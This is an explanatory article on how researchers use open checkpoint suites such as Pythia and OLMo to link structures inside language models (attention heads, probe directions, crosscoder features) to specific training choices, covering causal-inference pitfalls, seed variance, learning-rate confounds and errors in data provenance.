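# Attributing changes inside language models to training choices with open checkpoint suites

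## What open checkpoint suites release and what a causal claim about internals requires

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Most developers who publish a model release only its final weights. A few research groups also release the training data, the order in which it was used, and copies of the model saved during training, called checkpoints. Such a release is an open checkpoint suite. The best known are Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. Researchers use these suites to find out which training choice caused a structure inside the finished model. For example, a model may contain a component that copies repeated text. It may result from duplicated documents in the data, the order of the data, a training stage near the end, or none of these. Inspecting the finished model cannot show which of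 these is responsible, because all of these choices affected the same weights.

### How a training run proceeds

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and packs documents end to end into sequences of equal length. A batch is the group of sequences that the model processes in one step. At each step the model predicts every next token in the batch, a loss function measures how far off the predictions were, and an optimiser adjusts the weights (the numbers that make up the model) to reduce that loss. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, write the step in its simplest form as

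θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ∇L(θₜ₋₁, Bₜ)

where θₜ stands for the weights after step t, Bₜ for the batch, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment. Each update starts from wherever the previous one ended, so the weights at step 100,000 carry the influence of every batch before it. Change one early batch and all later weights differ, if only slightly.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one training step. It is enough to measure the model at that step but not to continue the run exactly. Adam, the optimiser used for most language models, keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares, called the optimiser state, and uses them to compute each update. If a researcher loads only the weights and resets these averages to zero, the updates will differ from those in the original run. An exact continuation also requires the run's position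 in the learning-rate schedule and in the training data.

The data loader is the program that serves the batches in sequence. If its files are public, anyone can look up what the model saw at step 40,000. The seed is the number that fixes the random parts of a run, chiefly the starting weights and the shuffle of the data. A new shuffle changes the composition of the batches as well as the data order. In Pythia, according to Lesci and colleagues, the developers shuffled the documents and packed them into sequences of 2,049 tokens with no marker between documents, and the model can attend across the boundaries. Another shuffle therefore gives a document new neighbours.

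Pretraining on broad text is usually the first of several stages. Midtraining continues on a smaller mixture rich in mathematics, code and question answering. Long-context extension teaches the model to handle longer inputs. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The training recipe is all these choices together, from the data mixture to the last stage.

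### Measuring something inside a model

An internal measure is a number that researchers compute from a model's weights or activations rather than from its answers. Activations are the intermediate values a model computes as it processes text.

The simplest such measure comes from a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. To find out whether a layer carries the grammatical number of a subject, a researcher collects activations for many sentences, labels them singular or plural, fits a linear classifier to some of them and tests it on the rest. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information and that a linear boundary can separate singular from plural. The direction perpendicular to that boundary is said to encode the concept. Probe accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses that direction.

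Attention heads need a different kind of score. For each token, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over earlier tokens, which determines how much information it draws from each. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Given "Mr Dursley ... Mr", it raises the probability of "Dursley". The prefix-matching score measures the finding step, not the copying. The researcher gives the model a block of k random tokens, repeated once. A token at position i in the repeat first appeared at i − k, and the token after that first appearance is at i − k + 1. The score is the head's attention to position i − k + 1, averaged over the repeat. A score near 1 indicates a strong induction head. Because the tokens are random, ordinary knowledge of language cannot produce such a score.

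Unlike probes and head scores, a crosscoder doesn't require the researcher to know what to look for. It is a dictionary of features learned jointly on the activations of several models or checkpoints. For any given text, all checkpoints share one list of feature strengths, most of them zero, but each checkpoint has its own output vector for each feature. The crosscoder reconstructs a checkpoint's activations from the shared strengths and that checkpoint's vectors. If a feature's vector is close to zero at step 1,000 and long at step 10,000, the feature arose in between. However, the crosscoder has its own training run and seed, so some of what it finds may come from the dictionary rather than the models.

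All three measures are difficult to compare across separate runs, because the parts of one model do not correspond to the parts of another. If two runs began from different weights, the third head in layer 5 of one has no special relation to the third head in layer 5 of the other. Directions do not carry over either, and a probe fitted to one model will generally fail on the other. A usable measure must therefore not depend on matching individual heads or directions between models. Examples are the highest prefix-matching score among all heads and the accuracy of a probe fitted afresh to each model. Within a single run this is mostly not a problem, since a head keeps its place from one checkpoint to the next.

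### The effect of one training choice

Write M(r, s) for the value of an internal measure at the end of a run with recipe r and seed s. Let A and B be two recipes that differ in one choice and agree in everything else. For a single seed, the effect of the choice is M(A, s) − M(B, s). The effect of the choice in general is the expected value under one recipe minus the expected value under the other,

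Δ = E[M(A, S)] − E[M(B, S)]

with both expectations taken over seeds S. A researcher interested in the middle of training replaces the final weights by the checkpoint at some step c on both sides.

Any given run followed either A or B, so it yields only one of the two terms. The other is a counterfactual, the value the measure would have had under the other choice with all else the same. Lesci and colleagues describe this using Donald Rubin's potential-outcomes framework. Their choice is whether the model trains on a particular text at a particular step, and their outcome is the log-probability that the model later assigns to that text. They can observe the outcome for the model that trained on the text, but not for the same model without the text, because that model never existed. Statisticians call the inability to observe both outcomes the fundamental problem of causal inference, and every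 study design for checkpoint suites tries to find a stand-in for the missing one.

A model, unlike a patient, can be trained again from the same seed with the other recipe. This helps, but the seed holds less constant than it appears to. If recipe B removes some documents, the same seed shuffles a shorter list, and the batches differ from the first step. If B changes the width of the network, the starting weights cannot match either. The second run also costs about as much as the first. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Five seeds for each of two recipes would cost $27.5 million at that rate.

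The number of seeds matters because Δ is a difference between averages. Suppose a probe reaches 81% accuracy in one run of A and 78% in one run of B, and accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, nearly as large as the 3-point gap. With ten runs on each side, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 0.9 points. One run on each side is not enough to estimate the spread across seeds, which is why EleutherAI later trained PolyPythias, a set of further Pythia runs with other seeds.

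Δ is an average over seeds, so it describes a training recipe rather than a particular model. Lesci and colleagues criticise earlier work on memorisation for averaging over starting weights and data orders, because that average describes an architecture and they wanted to study a particular model. A change in the data might strengthen induction heads under half of the seeds and weaken them by the same amount under the rest. Δ would then be zero even though the change had an effect in every run. So the claim "deduplication raises M" needs different evidence from the claim "this model has a high M because of deduplication".

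It is also hard to make A and B differ in only one choice. Removing duplicates from a corpus leaves fewer tokens, so the run must either end sooner or repeat some documents. Run length or repetition is then a confounder, because it changed along with the choice under study and could itself explain the difference. Two successive commercial releases under one product name differ in so many respects that the subtraction can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

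### What Pythia contains

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the *Pythia* suite for this kind of research after finding no existing suite that met their needs. They wanted public models trained on public data, checkpoints that researchers can link to the exact data seen up to that point, and design decisions that are consistent across model sizes. In the other families they surveyed, the model with the fewest checkpoints had 2 in OPT, 8 in BLOOM and 30 in GPT-Neo, while every Pythia model has 154.

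The original suite has models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, its English-language collection drawn from 22 sources, and once on a deduplicated copy. All models trained on the same version saw the same data in the same order. Each step processed 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and each run lasted 143,000 steps, or 299,892,736,000 tokens. Biderman and colleagues prioritized consistency over performance. They used this batch size even for models below 1 billion parameters, where it is four to eight times the usual size, so that a given step, such as step 40,000, corresponds to the same amount of training data in every model.

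The checkpoints begin with the untrained model at step 0. Ten more follow at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then one every 1,000 steps. This schedule limits how precisely researchers can date a change inside the model. The model trains on about a billion tokens between steps 512 and 1,000, and about 2.1 billion between consecutive checkpoints after that. An attention head that forms quickly may be absent in one checkpoint and fully formed in the next.

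EleutherAI distributes the tokenised training data with a tool that displays the contents of any batch. It advises users to download these files rather than tokenise the Pile again, since doing so may not preserve the order used in training. Joining the pieces of the deduplicated version takes more than a day.

Comparing models of different sizes holds the data and their order constant but varies more than the number of parameters. The 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers with 16 heads each, while the 1-billion model has 16 layers with 8 heads each. The peak learning rate falls from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the two largest. According to Pythia Paths, an unsigned online note on the suite, the configurations of the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models also omitted one value, so their initial weights came from a different distribution. If a concept direction appears earlier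 in the 12-billion model than in the 70-million one, the design does not separate the effect of size from the effects of depth, learning rate or initialisation.

### OLMo and other full releases

Pythia's models are small by current standards, and their training stops at pretraining. The OLMo line covers the later stages. The Allen Institute published the first OLMo and OLMo 2 in 2024, and Olmo 3, with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, in 2025. Ettinger and colleagues describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining on 100 billion, and long-context extension on 50 billion for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger. From the base models they derive Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Another variant, RL-Zero,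 applies reinforcement learning directly to the 7-billion-parameter base model so that researchers can study how the pretraining data affect that stage.

The institute released all intermediate checkpoints and the final model of each stage, with the training code and logs. It also released the data mixes, meaning the tokens it trained on, and the larger pools from which it drew them. The pools contain 9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 2 trillion for midtraining and 640 billion for long contexts. A mix may repeat some documents from the pool and leave others out, so a count made on the pool may differ from a count of what the model was trained on.

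Some stage checkpoints need careful handling. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining twice in parallel and then merged the results by averaging their weights, so no single training run produced the merged weights. If a probe improves between the end of pretraining and the merged checkpoint, the cause may be the new data or the averaging. Researchers need to measure the separate runs to find out.

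A model release described as "fully open" may still include few checkpoints. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes AMD's mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token. The release includes the weights, configurations, data mixtures and code, but it lists only six checkpoints, one from the end of each major training stage. The first comes after 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining. Researchers can use these checkpoints to compare the model before and after preference tuning, but not to determine when in pretraining an induction head formed.

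Other releases that Ettinger and colleagues or Liu and colleagues count as fully open include Stanford's Marin, Apertus, SmolLM3, the mixture-of-experts models OLMoE and Marco-MoE, and K2-V2 from the LLM360 project, which published the 7-billion-parameter Amber in 2023. The table compares the suites described above with an ordinary open-weight release.

| Release | What it fixes | What it varies | What it leaves out |
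|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Data order, batch size and number of steps within each copy | Model size, together with depth, width and learning rate; ordinary or deduplicated data | Post-training; more than one seed per size in the original suite |
| Olmo 3 | A documented data mix for each stage | Training stage; two sizes; Think, Instruct and RL-Zero variants | A ladder of small sizes; a set of repeated pretraining runs under other seeds |
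| Instella-MoE | One architecture and one size | Training stage | Checkpoints within a stage |
| Typical open-weight model | Nothing an outsider can verify | Often size | Pretraining data, their order and the complete recipe |

### Open weights and faulty provenance

Open weights are enough for every internal measure described above. Anyone can fit a probe to Qwen3.8-Max or compute head scores for DeepSeek-V4. But Liu and colleagues class these models, along with Kimi K3, Gemma 4 and Llama 4, as open-weight only, because their developers have disclosed at most part of the pretraining data and the full recipe. Without the recipe, a researcher cannot say what A was or construct a B that differs from it in only one choice.

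Undisclosed training data have already caused problems in research on reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues note that much of this work used open-weight models whose midtraining data were not disclosed. Where those data contained the evaluation questions, training with meaningless rewards improved scores as much as training with correct rewards. Someone who knew only about the last training stage would have credited reinforcement learning with something the model had learned in midtraining.

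Even when the training data are published, a causal claim can be wrong if the records linking the data to the checkpoints contain errors. There are several examples in Pythia, the most studied suite. The Pile contains 334 billion tokens under Pythia's tokeniser, but a training run stops at about 300 billion, so roughly a tenth of the corpus may never have reached the standard models. Biderman and colleagues warn of this and urge users to count with the released data loaders. Elsewhere in the same paper, they give the size of the Pile as 300 billion tokens, which makes the gap easy to miss. A researcher who uses counts from the whole Pile to measure how often a model saw a name will be wrong, by an amount that varies from name to name.

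Lesci and colleagues excluded the 2.8-billion-parameter model from their results because they had found "a potential mismatch" between its checkpoints and the data order, though they do not give a cause. If there is a mismatch, an analysis that pairs the checkpoint at step 50,000 with the first 50,000 batches would count some unseen text as seen, or the reverse, and inspecting the weights would not reveal the error. This would affect only studies that use the data order. A prefix-matching score does not use it, so it is as reliable on this model as on any other.

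In other cases, a model's name led to the wrong model. EleutherAI added a 14-million-parameter model after the original suite, at the request of interpretability researchers. A notice on its model card, EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M*, says that until 27 February 2026 the address held a model trained on the deduplicated Pile. The companion card, EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped*, still describes the deduplicated model as the only one of its size. Pythia Paths reports the same mix-up for the 31-million model. It adds that in the published PolyPythias evaluations, the baseline run at these two sizes was trained on deduplicated data and the other nine runs on the standard Pile, so comparing the baseline with the others compared corpora as well as seeds. Pythia Paths links to archived evaluation files as evidence, and EleutherAI's notice supports its account for the 14-million model. Pythia Paths is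 not reliable throughout, however. It says the public runs never separate starting weights from data order, but EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* card lists 160-million models that vary only one of the two.

Pythia also exists in two versions, so an outside study from early 2023 may describe models that have since been replaced under the same names. In the first version, three of the sizes used batches of about 4 million tokens, and the learning rate fell to zero for the two largest models but stopped at a tenth of its peak for the others. Biderman and colleagues retrained the whole suite and replaced the public models on 31 March 2023. They expected no significant change in their findings and reran all their analyses on the new models. Pythia Paths reports that the step labels also differ, with "step 1,000" in the first version meaning the 500th update for the three sizes with large batches.

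In *Model init does not correspond to paper's (and pre-trained weights') initialization scheme*, jacobpfau, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found that building Pythia from its configuration file in the site's standard software library gives starting weights of a very different kind from those in the released step 0. If a researcher trains a control model from these weights, it differs from the original in its initialisation as well as in whatever the researcher meant to change. Loading the released step 0 avoids the problem.

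Resuming a run from the middle also requires the optimiser state. Pythia Paths finds that EleutherAI's repositories in its native training format now hold many optimiser states, though their naming and coverage are uneven. The note proposes testing these states before relying on them, by replaying a single step under fixed software and hardware and checking that the loss and the resulting state match the original.

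## Following one training run through its checkpoints

The least demanding way to study a checkpoint suite is to follow one existing training run without changing it. A researcher computes the same internal measure at each checkpoint to see when it changes. Suppose the highest prefix-matching score among a Pythia model's heads is 0.05 at step 1,000 and 0.7 at step 2,000. That would mean an induction head formed between about 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens into training. Both checkpoints share an architecture, a tokeniser and starting weights, so differences in these cannot explain the change.

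### Attention heads that form, fade and replace one another

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of Pythia training, in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. A circuit is the smallest set of components and connections that reproduces a model's behaviour on a task. The components here are attention heads and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers. In one of the four tasks, the prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the correct continuation is "Mary".

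To find the circuit at a given checkpoint, they compared this prompt with a corrupted one in which Mary gives the drink. A gradient-based method estimated, for each connection, how much the model's preference for "Mary" would change if the connection carried activations from the corrupted prompt. They then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that on its own reached at least 80% of the full model's performance.

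In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which attend to the correct name and copy it, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance on the name task. The models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the task fastest. The larger 6.9-billion and 12-billion models, which Tigges and colleagues tested only for behaviour, had learning curves like that of the 160-million model.

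The agreement between model sizes is less precise than it sounds, because Pythia's checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart at this point and the range from 2 to 8 billion tokens covers only about four of them. Models of every size were also trained on the same first 2 billion tokens, so we can't tell from this result whether the amount of text matters or the particular text.

The head at a given position in the network can change function between checkpoints. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which raises the probability of the next item in a series (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), lost this behaviour late in training as a head in another layer took it up. Performance on the tasks did not fall. A researcher who followed only the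 original head would have wrongly recorded that the model had lost the ability.

Tigges and colleagues then asked whether the method of solving the name task had changed along with the heads. In the finished 160-million model they identified three steps. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others use this information to steer attention away from the repeated name, and the last group copies the remaining name or lowers the probability of the repeated one. For each step they computed

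share = (effect of disabling the heads in question) / (effect of disabling everything that could feed into the same step)

where the effect is the change in the model's preference for the correct name. The shares stayed stable once the circuit had formed. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. But since the three steps come from the finished model, the shares show how far earlier checkpoints already used its method and leave open what else those checkpoints did. The test also covers one simple task in one model family.

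In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found a similar turnover of heads in factual recall over a longer run. They examined OLMo-7B on 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada or the director of *The Godfather*, using 40 checkpoints between 20 and 838 billion tokens, plus the final model at about 2.7 trillion. For each model version, they traced the prediction of every token back through the network and kept the components whose contribution passed a threshold.

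They then gave each component a role according to where it was active. A "general" head is active at more than 10% of the token positions in the test sentences, averaged over all facts. An "entity" head doesn't pass that threshold overall but does pass it on the subject and answer tokens. A "relation-answer" head passes it only on the answers to one type of question, and an "answer-specific" head only on the answer to a single fact.

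The number of active heads rose from 113 of 1,024 at the first checkpoint to 423. General heads increased from 94 to 233 and answer-specific heads from 11 to 99. From one checkpoint to the next, general heads kept their role 95% of the time, while answer-specific heads kept theirs 48% of the time and became inactive 29% of the time.

Part of this turnover may come from how the roles are defined. A head counts as answer-specific if it takes part in predicting one token of one short answer, so a small change in its contribution can change whether it qualifies. Hakimi and colleagues say that moderate changes to the threshold did not alter the overall trends. They also point out that only a fifth of the answer-specific heads overlap between the last intermediate checkpoint and the final model, but the model was trained on nearly 1.9 trillion tokens between the two.

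The feed-forward layers looked much steadier, and most of them kept the general role throughout. Hakimi and colleagues warn that their method may favour this result, because each layer counts as one component even though it contains many neurons, and a large component is likely to take part in almost everything. The team also used a 90% threshold for these layers instead of 10%.

### Features that gain or lose importance

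With head scores and role definitions, researchers can find only what they have described in advance. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to follow features that they had not specified. Their task was subject–verb agreement, where a model should prefer "the keys are" to "the keys is". Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from chance (about 50%) at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion. They trained one crosscoder on the middle layer's output at the 1, 4 and 286 billion token checkpoints, with a dictionary of 16,384 features.

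To find out which features matter for the task, they started from a measure of the model's error on a sentence x,

m(x) = log p(wrong verb | x) − log p(correct verb | x)

The indirect effect (IE) of a feature at checkpoint c is the change in this error when the feature is set to zero:

IE(c) = m(x, feature set to zero) − m(x)

A positive value means that the feature helps the model choose the correct verb. The relative indirect effect compares the size of this effect across the checkpoints:

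RelIE(c) = |IE(c)| / ( |IE(1B)| + |IE(4B)| + |IE(286B)| )

The three values for a feature add up to 1. A feature that responds to the word fragment "-ans" scored 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, so its importance was greatest at 1 billion tokens and then declined. A feature for plural nouns that denote people scored 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30. A feature for prepositions scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99, so it mattered almost only at the end. In general, features for particular word fragments gave way to features for grammatical classes, and this shift continued after accuracy had levelled off at 4 billion tokens.

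OLMo-1B showed a similar trend up to 3 trillion tokens. In the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, features shared between languages replaced several earlier features that were specific to one language, though this happened less for Hindi and Arabic.

The score has some limitations. Because it is a ratio, it does not show how large an effect is, so Bayazit and colleagues apply a minimum indirect effect of 0.1. Because it uses absolute values, a feature that harms the prediction at one checkpoint and helps it equally at another appears to have kept the same role. They also estimated the effects from gradients instead of disabling each feature, and they acknowledge that such estimates do not strictly guarantee a causal relationship.

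Setting a feature to zero at 286 billion tokens shows whether that checkpoint uses the feature to choose a verb. Finding out why training produced the feature would require changing the training, even if the feature's indirect effect were computed exactly.

### Probes that reach their ceiling early

Probe accuracy soon stops changing during a training run, which limits its usefulness for tracking later changes. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, one every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000, or about 76 billion tokens. The probes had to separate sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Their accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reached about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed there.

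Fragility is meant to show what happens afterwards. Reblitz-Richardson adds random noise of increasing strength to the activations and records when the trained probe fails. The critical noise of a layer is

σ* = the smallest σ at which the probe's accuracy on h + ε falls below 60%, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

where h stands for the activations and σ for the standard deviation of the noise. A low σ* means a fragile encoding. Averaged over layers, σ* fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, although accuracy hardly moved.

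Most of that decline came from the scale of the activations. If all activations in a layer doubled, the layer would tolerate twice as much noise without separating the two kinds of sentence any better. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations to a common size for each layer and checkpoint, average critical noise stayed nearly flat over the same period, going from 13.8 to 15.0. The 1B model therefore gives little evidence that the encoding itself became more fragile after accuracy levelled off. Reblitz-Richardson still recommends unscaled noise for comparisons within one layer, including those between checkpoints. That advice is doubtful because the scale within a layer evidently changes during training too. The unscaled values fell in early, middle and late layers alike, and the correction removed the average decline.

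The same study shows how much the order of events can depend on the test data. Average probe accuracy reached 70% at step 1,000 for morally loaded words, 2,000 for positive and negative sentiment, about 5,000 for moral meaning that depends on context (as in lying "to protect" or "to humiliate" someone), and 6,000 for grammatical correctness. But the four datasets have exactly the same order of difficulty for a simple classifier that uses only which words occur, with no language model. The sequence may therefore be due more to the test sentences than to the model.

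Reblitz-Richardson has better evidence that the model encodes moral meaning in context. The probe was trained on three types of sentence and tested on a fourth that shared almost none of the decisive words. On the finished model it reached 85% accuracy, compared with 60% for the word-based classifier. In the early checkpoints, the probe's accuracy rose from 55% at the start to about 82% by step 9,000 and then held steady, which is good evidence that the information became available to a linear probe over those steps.

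### Why a date is not a cause

These studies establish when a structure appeared, what was already there and how long it lasted. This can help a causal argument, mainly by ruling out explanations. For example, if a probe finds a concept at the end of pretraining, midtraining did not create it. If induction heads form at 3 billion tokens, a batch at 50 billion tokens cannot have started their formation.

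Knowing when a change appeared does not single out one of the remaining explanations, because everything about a run changes with the step number. Suppose a feature appears between steps 10,000 and 11,000 of a Pythia run. The model may have needed the roughly 21 billion tokens it had seen by then. The cause may instead have been some group of documents in those 1,000 batches, the learning rate at that point, or another component that had to form first. All four explanations predict the same curve, and more frequent checkpoints would date the change more precisely but would not show which one is correct.

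The counterfactual for a change between steps 10,000 and 11,000 is a model trained for 11,000 steps without the suspected cause. The step-10,000 checkpoint doesn't provide this comparison, because it has also had 1,000 fewer steps of training. A run also has only one seed, so the change may appear at a different step in another run.

Hakimi and colleagues found that OLMo-7B first reached 80% accuracy on facts with a place as the answer at 104 billion tokens, and on facts with a person's name as the answer at 293 billion. They think the likely reason is that the training data contain many more prominent people than prominent places, which makes the right name harder to pick out. This is plausible, and they did look at the data, but the explanation goes further than the evidence because the two groups also differ in their question templates and in how often each fact occurs. Testing it would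 require changing the number of competing names and training again, much as researchers have tested the origins of induction heads by altering the data from a checkpoint onwards.

### Checkpoints with a high learning rate

A checkpoint from the middle of a run differs from a model trained on less data, mainly because of the learning rate, though many researchers treat the two as the same. At a high rate, every batch moves the weights a long way, and because each batch is a small sample of the data, part of that movement is noise. The weights keep moving around a good region without settling in it. When the rate falls towards the end of a run, the steps become smaller and the loss usually drops further.

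The schedule for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 shows how large the difference is. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the learning rate rises for 2,000 steps to a peak of 0.0003 and finally falls to a tenth of that. The first half of the schedule follows a cosine curve planned for 5 trillion tokens, so leaving aside the short warm-up, the rate after a fraction u of the planned tokens is

η(u) = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min)(1 + cos πu)

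At 2.5 trillion tokens, u is one half and the learning rate is 0.000165. A separate run planned for 2.5 trillion tokens on the same kind of curve would end at 0.00003. Both models could have been trained on the same text in the same order, but the learning rate at the mid-run checkpoint would be 5.5 times as high. If a probe scored higher on the final model from the shorter run, more data could not be the reason.

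The same problem affects comparisons within a run. Suppose a head's score barely changes for most of a run and rises in the last fifth. The additional text may have strengthened the head, or the lower learning rate may have reduced the noise in its weights. Very early changes are also hard to attribute, because the learning rate is still rising during the first steps.

Ettinger and colleagues report that the learning rate complicated their own monitoring, because it strongly influences how good a model looks in the middle of pretraining. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they say, one can anneal checkpoints at regular intervals, which means starting a short side run from each, reducing the learning rate to zero and testing the result. This took too much compute for the 32-billion model, so they averaged the weights of four checkpoints taken 1,000 steps apart, which also removes some of the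 noise. Neither method recovers the model that a shorter schedule would have produced. Annealing adds some training, and averaging yields weights that the run never passed through.

The four studies above measured the checkpoints as released. The slow later decline of the learning rate is unlikely to explain structures that form within a few billion tokens, such as name-mover heads. It is a more plausible explanation for changes near the end of training, including the late exchange of successor heads in Pythia and the features that Bayazit and colleagues found almost only at 286 billion tokens.

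### The step from pretraining to midtraining in Olmo 3

The training data also change abruptly at the boundary between two stages. Ettinger and colleagues report that the combined mathematics score of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was 23.5 after pretraining and 59.8 after midtraining, which added less than 2% to the number of tokens. Much else differs between the two stages, as the table shows, so we can't conclude from the scores alone that the mathematical data in the new mixture caused the improvement, or that any new feature found after midtraining came from those data.

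| Olmo 3 7B | Pretraining | Midtraining | Long-context extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 5.93 trillion | 100 billion | 50 billion |
| Main data | Web pages, academic PDFs, code and other natural text | About 58% synthetic text; the rest web pages, code and PDFs | 66% midtraining data, 34% long documents |
| Context window, in tokens | 8,192 | 8,192 | 65,536 |
| Treatment of documents | Joined and cut to equal length | Joined and cut to equal length | Packed to avoid cuts; no attention between documents |
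| Removal of benchmark questions | Not a focus | Yes | Yes |
| Mathematics score at the end | 23.5 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| Code score at the end | 19.8 | 31.9 | 30.6 |

The midtraining data differ from the pretraining data in several ways at once. About 19% of the midtraining mixture is synthetic mathematics, 20% is code, 14% is synthetic questions and answers, 8% is written-out reasoning and 6% is instructions with responses. The general web pages come from the top tenth by estimated quality, and Ettinger and colleagues did not keep the topic balance they had optimised for pretraining. Other language models, such as Qwen3 and GPT-4.1, generated much of the synthetic text, so the style of the text changes along with its subject.

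The learning-rate schedule also changes between stages. Ettinger and colleagues define each stage by its data and learning-rate schedule together, and they describe their full-length tests of midtraining mixtures as annealing runs. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they also averaged the weights of two parallel midtraining runs. The two runs scored 66.8 and 65.4 in mathematics and the averaged model scored 69.7, so about 3 to 4 points of the increase over the pretraining score of 48.4 came from averaging.

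Suppose a crosscoder finds a feature for checking intermediate results, and the feature is absent after pretraining but strong after midtraining. The researcher can say that it arose during midtraining, but the cause could be the mathematical texts, the code, the written-out reasoning, the style of the models that wrote the synthetic data, or the lower learning rate. Checkpoints from within the stage can narrow the timing. If the feature appears in the first few billion tokens, a gradual decline in the learning rate becomes a less likely cause, but all the new kinds of data remain candidates because they arrived together.

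A rise in the score doesn't prove a comparable change inside the model. Ettinger and colleagues trained on instructions with and without the special markers that separate turns in a chat. The score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, was 49 without the markers and 0 with them. The model trained with markers had begun to produce them itself, and its score dropped mostly because the grading software could no longer extract the answers.

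Ettinger and colleagues ran part of the missing comparison for the mathematics score. They trained on two alternative mixtures of 100 billion tokens each. One left out mathematics, code and written-out reasoning in favour of web text, questions and answers, and instructions, and it reached 27.5 in mathematics. The other did the reverse, though it kept some web text, and reached 60.8. A late version of the actual mixture reached 57.3. These runs started from earlier pretraining checkpoints, so their scores are not directly comparable with those in the table, but they show that another 100 billion tokens of annealing is not enough for a high mathematics score without the right data. Because mathematics, code and reasoning were added or removed together, the gap of about 33 points between the two alternatives can only be attributed to the whole change in data.

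The results for single data sources also need careful interpretation. Ettinger and colleagues report that CraneMath, a set of rewritten mathematical web pages, raised the GSM8K score by 27.4 points in a short annealing run. They measured this gain against the model before annealing, so it includes any effect of the lower learning rate and of the web text that made up the other half of the mixture. For several other sources, they used a better baseline, a run of equal length on web text alone. Compared with such a baseline, adding synthetic reasoning data raised GSM8K from 18.4 to 26.8. To explain the feature for checking results, a researcher would have to look for it in both the model trained with the added source and the model trained on web text alone.

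## Repeating a run with different random seeds

Suppose a researcher continues training a model on web text alone in one run and with added reasoning data in another. A probe for whether the model checks intermediate results then scores 0.03 higher on the model trained with reasoning data. The data may have caused the difference, but two runs on web text alone would also score differently if their seeds differed. The researcher therefore needs to know how much scores usually vary between seeds when the recipe is unchanged, and to judge any difference between recipes against that variation.

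### How many runs a difference of 0.03 needs

In this invented example, let the probe's score have a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds under both recipes. With n_A runs of one recipe and n_B runs of the other, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

SE = 0.02 × √(1/n_A + 1/n_B)

| Runs with reasoning data | Runs with web text alone | Standard error | 0.03 in standard errors |
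|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.028 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.021 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.013 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.009 | 3.4 |

With one run per recipe, the standard error of the gap is 0.02 × √2, or about 0.028. If the scores follow a normal distribution, seeds alone would produce a gap of 0.03 or more in about 29% of such comparisons. With ten seeds per recipe, seeds alone would very rarely produce a gap that large.

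The row with one run against ten describes a common situation, because a public suite may supply ten unchanged runs while the researcher can train only one altered run. More unchanged runs would hardly help, because the altered run still has its own random deviation of about 0.02, so the ratio can never exceed 1.5.

The standard deviation across seeds is itself an estimate. If ten runs give 0.02, the 95% confidence interval for the true value is about 0.014 to 0.037. With two runs, the number used in one experiment on toxic training data, the same estimate has an interval of about 0.009 to 0.64, which is too wide to be useful. The estimate also applies only to the measure and model size it was computed for. A small spread in benchmark accuracy doesn't imply a small spread in an induction head's score.

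### Ten seeds at each of five sizes

Anyone can measure this spread for small Pythia models without training anything. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the Pythia recipe with nine new seeds at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Together with the five existing runs, the 45 new ones give ten seeds per size, and each run has 154 checkpoints. They trained on the standard Pile and published the shuffled data for every seed. They lacked the compute to go beyond 410 million parameters, so the spread at 12 billion is unknown.

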